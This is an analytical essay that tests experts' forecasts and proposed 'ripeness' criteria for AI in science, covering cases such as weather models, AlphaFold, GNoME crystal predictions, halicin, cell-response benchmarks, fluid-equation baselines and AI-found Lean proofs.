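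Learned ensembles do better still. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that learned ensembles predicted extreme heat over land better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every forecast time. This held for record-breaking heat too, and the learned ensembles missed fewer records. In *Beyond the record* (2026), learned ensembles also came out ahead on most of the variables examined, even beyond local historical records. The doubt about extremes was therefore right about the first generation of models, which predicted too few records, but not about machine learning in general.

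It is still doubtful whether machine-learning models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. A local record is often ordinary weather elsewhere, and a network trained on the whole globe can draw on those other places. In April 2024, Dubai had far more rain than any of ECMWF's 1,800 reference forecasts for the area, none of which reached 25 millimetres. Experimental versions of AIFS predicted well above that in advance, as did the physics-based ensemble, although all the systems underestimated the actual rainfall. But when University of Chicago researchers removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data, the model could not produce storms of that strength. AIFS also still underestimates cyclone intensity, even though it tracks cyclones better than the physics-based model.

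The doubt that machine learning could do without physics-based systems has held up best. Rasp and Thuerey noted that even a perfect learned model would need a starting state, and that the data assimilation used to produce one relied on physics-based models. AIFS still got its starting state this way when it went into operation, and its training data came from the same source. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) lists ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, as the training data for many models, including 43 years of hourly data for Pangu-Weather. Aardvark, which forecasts directly from raw observations, also used ERA5 in training. ECMWF's prototype that learns from observations alone produces good forecasts but was still behind the physics-based system in 2025.

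So nobody had yet replaced the whole forecasting chain with a system as good as ECMWF's, which was Schultz and colleagues' actual target. In their 2024 review, Olivetti and Messori describe the 2021 paper as calling for breakthroughs before deep learning could "compete with physics-based weather forecasts", which is a much easier target. The doubt would have been badly wrong about that easier target, but it may have been right about the original one for at least four years.

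The expectation that networks would need built-in physics has fared worse. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS all learned from data without explicit conservation laws. Physical constraints can help, but accurate forecasts up to ten days ahead have not required them. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* describes NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for large-scale air flow with learned components, as the first model based on machine learning to make accurate ensemble forecasts. It is less clear whether the lack of physical constraints matters for other uses. A 2023 study found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the "butterfly effect", the rapid growth of tiny differences in the starting state. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether such departures are faults in a model that forecasts accurately.

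### Protein structure, contest by contest

Every two years, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams predict the shapes from the amino acid sequences alone, and assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. Nobody can train on these shapes beforehand, so CASP avoids the leaks that Schultz and colleagues found in weather studies.

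The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. After lining up the predicted and real shapes, assessors count the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If 20% of a protein is within 1 ångström, 40% within 2, 70% within 4 and 90% within 8, the score is 55. The organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory structure.

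In the hardest category, proteins that resemble no known structure, the best team's median score never got much above 40 in the decade up to 2016. DeepMind entered for the first time in 2018 and scored a little under 60. It produced good overall shapes for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the next best team. Kohli acknowledges that this still fell short of what biologists needed. In 2020, a redesigned AlphaFold reached a median of 87 in the hardest category and 92.4 over all targets, with a typical error of 1.6 ångströms, about the width of an atom.

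The chemist and Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said that the advance in protein structure prediction had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". DeepMind published the remark with its results in November 2020, and the OECD's *Artificial intelligence for science and engineering* reprints it. It is good evidence of how surprised the field was, but it is not a forecast, because Ramakrishnan was describing after the event what other people would have predicted.

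The contest scores at least show that surprise was reasonable. In 2016, after ten years of nearly flat results, a biologist had little reason to expect a score of 87 within four years. By the end of 2018, though, a straight line through the 2016 and 2018 scores would have given a score in the high 70s for 2020, so anyone who still expected to wait decades was ignoring recent evidence.

Some specialists had also been more hopeful much earlier. In 2005, Yang Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick examined 1,489 medium-sized proteins and found that the public archive already held a structure of similar shape for essentially all of them, even after they excluded closely related proteins. They argued that the archive was in principle enough to solve the prediction problem for such proteins, if someone could find a better way to match sequences to shapes. In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago showed that deep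 networks could predict which amino acids touch each other far better than earlier methods. People working on the problem could therefore see where progress was heading, though not how fast it would come.

### What kind of mistake was it?

Experts can make wrong forecasts by misjudging the problem, the available inputs or how quickly methods improve. The weather and protein cases include all three mistakes, each of which needs a different remedy.

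Schultz and colleagues expected deep learning to be better suited to replacing the whole chain, from raw observations to finished products, than to replacing only the physics-based model on its grid. Replacing the model proved easier because reanalysis offers decades of complete, uniform data, while a network that starts from raw observations has to cope with gaps and errors, which they had themselves listed as obstacles. Durran and colleagues correctly argued that a forecast needs fewer numbers than a physics-based model does. According to ECMWF, the early successful models used about 13 vertical levels and steps of about six hours, while its own model uses 137 levels and steps of nine minutes. But Durran and colleagues underestimated how much detail was needed, since the models that beat ECMWF's used many more variables and finer grids than their network.

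Pangu-Weather and GraphCast learned from the reanalysis that Rasp and Thuerey had considered too small. Their own results probably explain part of this misjudgment. Rasp and Thuerey trained networks to jump directly to a chosen day, and overfitting got worse the further ahead the network had to predict. A network that predicts only the next six hours has an easier task with the same data. Rasp and Thuerey had tried repeating short steps, but the errors amplified themselves, a problem that GraphCast later reduced by training on chains of steps. The amount of data needed therefore depended on the method, and they could measure it only for the methods they had.

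Nearly everyone underestimated how quickly methods would improve. Schultz and colleagues' survey of network designs in weather research, which ended in July 2020, did not include the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or graph networks, which represent data as points joined by links. Researchers adapted transformers to images that October, and Pangu-Weather used that adaptation. Keisler's model and GraphCast used graph networks. Olivetti and Messori also credit large technology companies, which brought machine learning specialists and far more computing power. Each of Pangu-Weather's four networks took about 16 days to train on 192 graphics processors, roughly 3,000 times the processor-days of one of Rasp and Thuerey's runs.

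Protein structure is the clearest case in which experts misjudged only the pace of progress. Between the 2018 and 2020 contests, the goal stayed the same and the archive of known structures grew by less than a fifth, but the best median score on the hardest proteins rose by nearly 30 points. Most of that gain must have come from better methods, which are much harder to predict than the archive's growth.

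### Choosing the doubters afterwards

Anyone who looks for experts who were wrong about a success will find some. These cases are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, because the same search would miss experts who doubted something that then didn't happen.

In weather forecasting, whether doubts about neural networks proved right depended on when they were expressed. Researchers first applied neural networks to weather in the early 1990s. Suppose somebody had predicted every year from 1991 to 2021 that no network would beat a leading global physics-based model within the next ten years. Keisler's result came in 2022, so the 21 predictions made through 2011 would have been right and the 10 made after that wrong. Describing this history, Schultz and colleagues wrote that earlier waves of enthusiasm for neural networks faded because the networks rarely did much better than existing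 methods.

DeepMind's successes are a particularly poor sample for measuring how often expert doubt is mistaken, because Kohli's team deliberately picks problems that specialists expect to stay unsolved for years. Whenever the team solves one quickly, the specialists will seem to have been wrong, though they may have been right about how far traditional methods would get. A fair measure would require forecasts made at the same date about many problems, including those still unsolved.

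## How well would the tests have predicted what succeeded and what disappointed?

A fair scorer judges each problem by how it looked before the attempt, because almost any solved problem looks ripe afterwards. In 2026, Kohli wrote that protein folding had "all the right ingredients", including a rich supply of known structures. Hassabis has called the same supply "just about enough". In 2016, with no successful model to go by, a cautious scorer could have marked the problem down for lack of data.

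The table applies the tests in this way to eight problems. Go, protein structure, weather and plasma control have already come up. The other four are:

- Crystal stability: whether a proposed arrangement of atoms would hold together or break up into other compounds.
- Antibiotic discovery: finding molecules that stop bacteria from growing.
- Differential equations: working out, for example, how a fluid will move, from equations that relate its changes over space and time.
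- Cell responses: predicting how a cell's activity changes when biologists turn its genes up or down.

| Problem, and when judged | Search space | Objective | Data or simulator | Cheap checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, before 2016 | Yes: about 10^170 positions | Yes: win or loss | Yes: the rules are a perfect simulator | Yes | Success |
| Protein structure, 2016 | Yes: about 10^300 shapes | Yes: match to the laboratory structure | Yes, narrowly: about 120,000 structures | Yes, against known structures | Success |
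| Weather, 2020 | No: one forecast, calculated step by step | Yes: error against the recorded weather | Yes, though some experts thought the records too few | Yes | Success |
| Plasma control, before 2022 | Yes: 19 coils, 10,000 settings a second | Yes, though made up of several goals | Yes: a simulator | Yes, in simulation | Success |
| Crystal stability, 2021 | Yes: more than a billion candidates | Yes: calculated energy | Yes: 69,000 crystals and a simulator | Yes for the energy, no for making the crystal | Energies predicted well, new materials mostly unproven |
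| Antibiotic discovery, 2019 | Yes: about 10^60 molecules | Yes: bacteria stop growing | No: 2,335 molecules | Yes: a growth test in a dish | Success in finding candidates |
| Differential equations, about 2020 | No: each problem has one answer | Yes: error against a trusted solution | Yes: existing solvers make as much as anyone wants | Yes | Mostly unproven gains |
| Cell responses, about 2022 | Yes: about 186 million pairs of genes | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper: millions of cells | No: costly experiments and noisy results | Disappointing up to 2025, still unsettled |

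Some of these marks could reasonably go the other way. As marked, five problems pass all three parts of Hassabis's test, and three of them (Go, protein structure and plasma control) succeeded. The other three problems each fail one part, and two of them, weather and antibiotics, succeeded. The success rate was 60% for problems that passed and 67% for those that failed, so the test did not separate successes from disappointments in this small set.

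### Successes the three-part test would have missed

Weather forecasting fails the search-space condition because a forecaster calculates a forecast from the present state of the atmosphere rather than searching a vast set of candidates for the best one. Anyone applying the three conditions strictly in 2020 would have rejected the problem two years before learned models began to beat leading physics-based ones. There are good reasons to treat the search-space condition as optional, and dropping it would correct this error. But it would also admit differential equations, which the strict test correctly rejects, so the total number of errors would stay the same.

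Antibiotic discovery fails the data test. Kohli describes how Regina Barzilay's team at MIT used deep learning to find that a molecule once studied as a diabetes treatment and then dropped, which they named halicin, was a potent antibiotic. Stokes, Yang and colleagues report in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020) that they tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli*, and 120 stopped it from growing. They trained a neural network on the results, used it to rank about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates, and tested 99 of the most promising in the laboratory. Of these, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, including halicin, which also cured mice of infections with drug-resistant bacteria.

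About 5% of the training molecules worked, compared with 52% of the network's picks. The two collections differ, so the comparison is rough, but that difference probably explains only a small part of the tenfold improvement. The team then ranked more than 107 million molecules from an online catalogue and tested 23, of which eight worked.

So few examples were enough because the network only had to put enough good molecules near the top of a list that a laboratory could test quickly. Nearly half of the 99 picks failed, but the team lost only what it spent testing them. A chemist who wants to calculate a dose from a predicted solubility needs a much more accurate model, because no quick test will catch a mistake before it matters. How much data counts as "lots" therefore depends on how easily someone can check the output, a factor the three-part test leaves out.

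The team also searched only about 6,000 molecules that chemists had already made, out of the 10^60 that could exist. And stopping bacteria in a dish or a mouse is only a proxy for curing patients, since many molecules that do the first are toxic or fail in people. The project succeeded in finding a candidate drug, but the slow and expensive checks come after that.

### Crystals: a clear objective that left something out

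Crystal stability passes all three parts of the test. The best-known attempt to predict it, DeepMind's GNoME (2023), was highly successful by its own objective. GNoME learned to approximate density functional theory, which is itself an approximate quantum-mechanical method for calculating a crystal's energy.

A crystal is stable, in this sense, if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound AB whose energy is 400 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom below that of the pure elements. The atoms in a proposed crystal A₃B could instead form AB and leftover A, with half the atoms in each, at an average of −200 meV per atom. A₃B is therefore stable by a margin of 50 if its calculated energy is −250, but would tend to break down into AB and A if its energy is −150. Chemists call the line of lowest energies across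 all mixtures of A and B the convex hull, and a stable crystal lies on it.

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues describe a loop that they ran for six rounds:

1. Make candidates by altering known crystals, more than a billion over the whole project.
2. Have the network predict their energies and discard the unpromising ones.
3. Calculate the energies of the rest with density functional theory.
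4. Train the network again with the new results included.

At the start, fewer than 6% of the candidates the network selected were stable. By the end, more than 80% were, and the network's typical error had fallen to 11 meV per atom. The team added 381,000 crystals to the 48,000 that researchers had already calculated to be stable. A more accurate method confirmed 84% of the new crystals made of two or three elements. Experimenters elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. Kohli writes that DeepMind called the release equivalent to 800 years of progress.

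The 736 matches are encouraging, but they do not give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the other compounds on the list. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, assessed the quality of the list. Both are experimental chemists with decades of experience making new compounds. They read the first 250 of about 2,000 entries in the online explorer and picked 10 compounds at random from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once.

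Some of Cheetham and Seshadri's objections are about usefulness. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contain strongly radioactive elements such as actinium, and a tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Other objections are about novelty, because all ten of the randomly chosen compounds had a recognisable relative among known crystals. But if 30% of the entries had entirely new structures, a random sample of ten would still contain none of them about 3% of the time, so the sample is too small to rule out a good deal of novelty. They also expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds.

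Their most serious objection is about the objective. Many predicted crystals assign nearly identical elements to separate, fixed positions. In TbSmSeO₂, for example, the metals terbium and samarium each have their own place. They have the same charge and almost the same size, so in a real sample they would almost certainly mix at random, and the "new" crystal would be a blend with a structure chemists already know. The calculation misses this because it describes matter at absolute zero, where disorder has no advantage. At a temperature T, mixing two elements in equal parts lowers the free energy, which decides what forms, by

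kT ln 2

for each mixed position, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this comes to about 76 meV. Two of every five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ sit in such positions, so disorder is worth about 30 meV per atom, nearly three times GNoME's typical error. A network that predicted the calculated energy perfectly would still name the wrong crystal. The objective was clear, and it was a proxy for what can be made in a furnace.

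Experiments since then support this diagnosis more than they support a complaint about AI. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, grouped 167,500 experimentally reported crystals into families of similar structure. Of the crystals that experimenters reported after 2010, 61% fell into families known by that year. The figure was 36% both for a public sample of 5,000 GNoME structures and for theoretical crystals proposed with conventional calculations. Calculated crystals therefore fell into known families less often than experimental ones, whether or not machine learning was used. The GNoME sample is a selection from its full output, and a crystal outside the known families may be a real discovery.

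*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used another model to estimate which GNoME structures chemists could make, and selected 92,310 of 554,054, about one in six. That estimate is itself a model prediction. Attempts to make predicted crystals are better evidence, and several have had problems with what counts as new. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. Its team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, which it had cross-checked against DeepMind's predictions. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none were new. The team later corrected the count to 36 of 57 and explained that the targets had been new to its prediction platform. It had also counted partly disordered versions as successes.

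In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) filtered candidates from GNoME and two other databases by how easy they would be to make. They then made 7 of 16 targets in three days. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, six of the seven had already appeared in the literature.

Di Gianluca and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the objective itself. They took 34 three-element compounds that public databases other than GNoME's release listed as stable or nearly so, melted the ingredients together, and examined the results with X-rays. Three compounds formed a previously unreported structure that at least one database had predicted, a success rate of 9% (95% interval 3% to 23%). A fourth formed a new structure different from the predicted one. In ten cases, elements predicted to occupy separate sites in the crystal had mixed, as Cheetham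 and Seshadri had warned. The team tried only one quick synthesis method, so some of the failures might succeed with another.

They also cite a much better result from another group, which worked within one well-understood family of compounds, did its own calculations, and made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted, all in the predicted structure. Predicting stable crystals seems ripe for machine learning within some families, where the calculated energy is a good guide to what forms, but much less ripe across the whole periodic table.

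### Cells: many measurements, few experiments

Biologists measure a gene's activity, or expression, by counting the RNA copies a cell makes from it. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they can turn a chosen gene up or down and see how every other gene responds. A model that predicted these responses could help find drug targets without an experiment for each candidate. By 2024, several groups had published neural networks to do this, some pretrained on measurements from millions of cells.

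*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven such models on data from an experiment in which biologists increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes, and measured the expression of 19,264 genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The team repeated this five times with different random halves.

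The main baseline is an addition sum. If y_A and y_B are the expression of some gene after biologists turn up A alone and B alone, and y₀ is its expression in untouched cells, all on a logarithmic scale, then the prediction for both changes together is

y_A + y_B − y₀.

For values of 2.5, 2.3 and 2.0, that gives 2.8. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

The sum is hard to beat because genes rarely combine in unexpected ways. Of 124,000 measured responses to pairs, only 5,035, about 4%, differed from the sum by more than chance would explain. A biologist would want a model to find these exceptions, but none of the models found them better than a baseline which assumes that the cells do not change at all.

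The team also tested the models' predictions for genes that were never altered in the training data. The simplest baseline predicted the same response for every gene, the average across the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat this baseline or a slightly more elaborate linear model. The test was limited to four data sets, all from cancer cell lines. But the team asked the models' developers to check its code, which makes careless use of the models a less likely explanation for their poor results.

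One result suggests why the problem looked riper than it was. Pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells helped very little, while a simple linear model pretrained on experiments that altered genes in a different cell line beat everything else. Measurements of undisturbed cells show which genes tend to be active together, but seldom which gene drives which. The number that mattered was how many different genes biologists had altered, 100 in this experiment, but anyone who asked in 2022 whether the field had lots of data would have counted millions of cells.

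Other comparisons broadly agree. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten data sets. In 2025, the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, ran an open contest using data from about 300,000 cells in which its scientists had turned down 300 different genes. More than 300 teams made final submissions, but according to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models were still not consistently beating naive baselines on every measure. The winning team added ordinary statistics to its network because a network alone did not reliably do better.

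The contest, which used three scores, also showed how unclear the objective was. Almost every team did worse than the baseline on average error, so the leading teams ignored that score and aimed at the other two. One of these measured whether a model's predictions for different genes could be told apart, and a team could raise it just by making its predicted changes larger. The team in second place openly designed its entry around that score because it carried about twice the weight of another. The problem appeared only when hundreds of teams optimised for the scores. A judge in 2022 would probably have called the objective clear, since predicted expression is easy to compare with measured expression.

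Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, ran a much broader test, with 13 methods, 25 data sets and 24 measures. On most data sets, predicted and measured expression correlated above 0.95, with little difference between models. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because most genes barely respond to most changes, so a model can score well by predicting nearly the same cell it started with. Measures of the change in expression were more informative. PerturbNet was best at identifying which genes respond to changes in new single genes and in pairs of genes. No method reliably predicted responses in new types of cell. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, also notes that newer benchmarks have found measures on which pretrained models do better, and concludes that "the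 jury is still out".

The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict responses in six cell lines without seeing any altered cells from them, although they could train on any other data (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Illumina (2026), a maker of gene-sequencing machines, won and credited its Billion Cell Atlas. The headline of DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) says that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. This fits the 2025 finding that experiments on altered cells were too scarce. The problem may therefore be ripening as laboratories run more of these experiments.

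### Differential equations: weak baselines

Engineers use solvers that calculate fluid flow on a grid in small time steps, as physics-based weather models do. These solvers are slow on a fine grid, so many researchers have trained neural networks on their output, hoping to get the same answers faster. The objective is clear, the solver can produce unlimited training data, and anyone can check a result against a trusted solution.

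McGreivy and Hakim's 2024 review, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, found 76 articles that claimed machine learning beat a standard numerical method on a fluid problem. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline for the comparison.

A common mistake is to compare a fast, rough network with a slow, precise solver. Suppose a solver for a two-dimensional flow takes 512 seconds on a grid of 512 × 512 points. Halving the number of points in each direction cuts the work by a factor of eight, because the solver handles a quarter as many points and takes half as many time steps. On a 64 × 64 grid, it takes one second. If a network takes half a second and is about as accurate as the solver on the coarse grid, its developers can say it is about 1,000 times faster than the fine-grid solver, even though it is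 only twice as fast as a solver of equal accuracy.

McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers often leave unfavourable results out of their papers or do not publish them. Their review shows that a reader who counted published successes around 2020 would have greatly overestimated how ripe the problem was. Networks may still be able to speed up these calculations, since sixteen of the articles made a claim without a weak baseline, and a weak baseline leaves the true size of an advantage unknown.

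Weather forecasting rests on the same sort of equations, yet networks succeeded there. One difference is that weather models train on reanalysis, which draws on decades of observations, so they can learn to correct a physics-based model's mistakes. A network trained on a solver's output can be faster than the solver but not more accurate. Another difference is that GraphCast had to beat ECMWF's forecasts, so its success could not have come from choosing a weak baseline.

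### Would cheap checking have done better?

According to the table, answers are easy to check for seven of the eight problems, and five of those seven succeeded. The exception, cell responses, disappointed. The test that Wei and Karpathy proposed would therefore have predicted all five successes, but it would also have wrongly predicted success for crystals and differential equations.

Progress on crystals stopped about where the quick checks did. A computer can calculate a crystal's energy, and GNoME became very good at predicting it. Finding out whether the crystal forms takes a laboratory, and progress there is unproven. Antibiotics show the same pattern, because a growth test is much quicker than a clinical trial. The cell contest failed mainly on Wei's conditions of low noise and agreement about what counts as good. Speed was less of a problem, since the organisers could score any number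 of entries against results they already had.

Differential equations are an exception. Checks are fast, accurate and graded, and the problem is known to be solvable because existing solvers already solve it. But machine learning had little room to improve on the ordinary methods, which mathematicians had spent decades making very efficient. Griffin and colleagues' wish for problems where AI is "additive" covers this, but neither the Nobel slide nor Wei's list does.

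The table would therefore be more useful with a column for how well the simplest existing method performs. This is often easy to measure beforehand. The addition that beat seven neural networks takes almost no computing, and a solver runs faster on a coarse grid than on a fine one. Machine learning can still succeed where the baseline is strong, as it did in weather forecasting, but a team that has not measured the baseline cannot tell whether it is making progress.

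### A test drawn from its own successes

The main weakness of the evidence for the three-part test is that Hassabis built the test from AlphaGo and AlphaFold, the worked examples in the lecture where he presented it. These two successes cannot also confirm the test, because any list of conditions drawn from them will fit them.

Plasma control barely counts as independent either, since it came out of the same laboratory and appeared shortly before the list was complete. Only two problems in the table, crystals and cells, passed the test and had results that arrived after it. The work on crystals succeeded only by its own proxy, and the work on cells has mostly disappointed.

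The success rate of the problems that passed depends on which problems are in the table, and this selection is harsh on the test. Matrix multiplication passes all three parts, and AlphaTensor's results came out later in 2022. Proving theorems in Lean also passes, and AI has made great progress on it since. Adding these two problems would raise the success rate, but adding others could lower it again, and there is no agreed list of all the problems researchers have tried.

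A list would be hard to compile, because a team that gives up after a year seldom writes a paper about it. McGreivy and Hakim found that even published work tends to underreport unfavourable results. The table includes three disappointments only because other scientists re-examined published claims. Timing is a problem for Wei's test and Karpathy's, because both date from 2025, when most of the outcomes in the table were already known.

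Hindsight also affects the individual marks. If a judge in 2016 had decided that the roughly 120,000 protein structures then known were too few, the test would have missed the success on protein structure. If a judge in 2022 had counted altered genes instead of cells, the cell problem would have failed the test, and the test would have correctly rejected it. Someone who knows the outcome can easily make such choices to fit it without meaning to.

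### How little eight cases establish

Suppose that every mark is right and that three of the five problems that passed succeeded. The success rate is 60%, but so small a sample is compatible with a wide range of true rates. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 5, it runs from about 23% to 88%. A more conservative method gives 15% to 95%. So the test might pick out problems that nearly always succeed, or problems that fail more than three times in four.

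Changing one judgement shifts the interval considerably. If crystal stability counts as a success because GNoME predicted the energies, four of five cases succeeded and the interval is 38% to 96%. Excluding Go and protein structure, because the test was derived from them, leaves one success in three and an interval of 6% to 79%. These intervals also assume that the cases are a random sample of problems, which they are not.

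The success rate of problems that pass the tests means little unless it is compared with the rate for problems that fail them. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, the tests would be very useful, but a trial would need about 42 problems of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At its pace of roughly two new problems a year, DeepMind's science unit would need about four decades to try all 84, including 42 that it expected to fail.

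A cheaper trial would rely on research that people across the field do for their own reasons. Several judges could independently score a long list of open problems now and publish the scores with a definition of success and a five-year deadline. The list would have to include problems that fail the test. At the deadline, someone would compare the scores with the results. CASP has long done something similar for protein predictions. The judges should also record how strong the existing methods are, so that nobody can later claim success by choosing a weak baseline.

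### The defence: a guide for choosing projects

A defender of the three-part test can reply that this holds it to the wrong standard. Hassabis's slide is headed "What makes for a suitable problem for AI?" and gives no success rate. On this view, the conditions help a laboratory decide what to look at first, and it has to choose somehow.

If a project costs one unit and a success is worth V units, the project is worth trying when its chance of success is more than 1/V. At 23%, the bottom of the interval, a success must be worth a little over four times the cost. AlphaFold was surely worth far more than four times what DeepMind spent on it, so a laboratory looking for results on that scale can sensibly act on a test with very uncertain accuracy. The conditions also help after a project has started. For example, asking what data the cell models lack shows that they need more experiments on altered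 cells, which is roughly what the best teams of 2026 went out and found.

The reply is weaker when people use the test to turn problems down. If the test wrongly approves a problem, the project fails and people can see the error, but if it wrongly rejects one that nobody then tries, there is no record of what the work would have yielded. A laboratory with a strict rule about data would have rejected the search that found halicin and would never have learned of its mistake.

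DeepMind does not seem to apply the test so strictly. It worked on weather forecasting, which involves no combinatorial search, and Hassabis's lecture lists the result among its achievements. That supports the claim that the test is only a guide. But if a laboratory can set the guide aside whenever a problem looks promising for other reasons, its successes are evidence of good judgement about problems, and much weaker evidence for the three conditions.

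## Do general pretrained models make the tests obsolete?

Any test of ripeness is based on the methods of its day, so it can go out of date. *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) gave an early list of eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning, covering jobs of every kind, not only research. The criteria are specific enough to score, and the table gives a judgement on how each one stands in late 2026.

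| A task suits machine learning if it has | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Weakened: people can describe a task to a general model in ordinary language |
| Large digital data sets of inputs with their outputs | Weakened where the relevant knowledge is already in writing |
| Clear feedback, with definable goals and measures | Stands |
| No long chains of reasoning that rely on broad background knowledge or common sense | Fallen |
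| No need for a detailed explanation of the decision | Weakened: a formal proof justifies every step, but most predictions come without reasons anyone can check |
| Tolerance for error, with no need for provably correct answers | Fallen wherever a program can check the answer |
| A pattern that does not change quickly over time | Stands for models that learn from past records |
| No need for dexterity or mobility | Stands for language models, and matters wherever the checker is a laboratory |

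Brynjolfsson and Mitchell would have little reason to object to these marks, because they wrote that their list applied to the dominant approach of the time, learning from examples with known answers, and that other approaches would probably suit other tasks. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*, researchers also scored every task in O*NET, a database of occupations, on a longer version with 23 criteria to predict which jobs machine learning would affect most. An outdated criterion would skew these predictions.

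Brynjolfsson (2019) told a committee of the US Congress that people did better than machines at most tasks other than turning inputs into outputs, and would "almost surely continue to do so for decades". That forecast failed within seven years for programming and mathematics. In the 2017 article, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell expected software to take over even some creative work, such as designing a heat exchanger, when people can specify the goal well and a program can evaluate the solutions. That prediction has held up better, and it is close to verifier's law, which was proposed eight years later.

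### Why long reasoning stopped being an obstacle

In 2017 there was a good reason to think that long reasoning would defeat machine learning. A model that learns from statistics makes mistakes, and in a long argument one mistake is enough. If a proof has L steps and the model gets each step right with probability r, it gets the whole proof right with probability

r^L.

For 1,000 steps at 99% each, that is about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose a program checks every step and the model tries again after each failure. The model then needs about

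L/r

attempts in total, or 1,010, and the finished proof is correct. The criteria about long reasoning and provable correctness therefore fell together, and both fell because of the checker. The calculation leaves out the choice of which steps to attempt, which takes mathematical knowledge. General models get much of that knowledge from pretraining.

The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's general model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*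 (2026).

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), including one of a version with only 76,000 lines.

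A month earlier, AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that involve up to three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. According to the hypothesis, the time any method takes grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithms take time 2^o(n), so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows.

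OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026 with a proof in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, with no human input. Only a proof could have settled the matter, because the claim covers every n and the algorithm can be run on only some examples.

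A judge applying the tests to this problem in early 2026 would probably have called it hopeless. Many results in the field assumed that no such algorithm existed, so the judge would have wrongly concluded that the problem lacked structure that a search could exploit.

These results also weaken Wei's view that someone working on a single unsolved problem needs a graded score. Lean can verify an intermediate result, but it doesn't measure how close that result is to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The most likely explanation is that skill from many easier problems carried over, so the model needed much less guidance from the score on this one.

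### Does broad pretraining remove the need for data?

Nobody had a collection of proofs of the Riemann hypothesis to train on. The model learned from other people's written mathematics and from practice. So for problems of this kind, a field no longer has to gather its own data set first. Somebody still has to supply the practice, and there isn't enough of it for scientific work outside mathematics.

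Developers provide it through training environments, each of which combines a task, input data, software to work with and a program that marks the result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *POSEIDON*, call these environments a major bottleneck for scientific agents. They built a system that turns public research code into environments automatically. It runs a published analysis, stores the output as the answer, and then sets up to four kinds of task:

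- Reproduce the whole analysis.
- Carry out one part of it.
- Write a function that the system has removed.
- Find and fix an error that the system has inserted.

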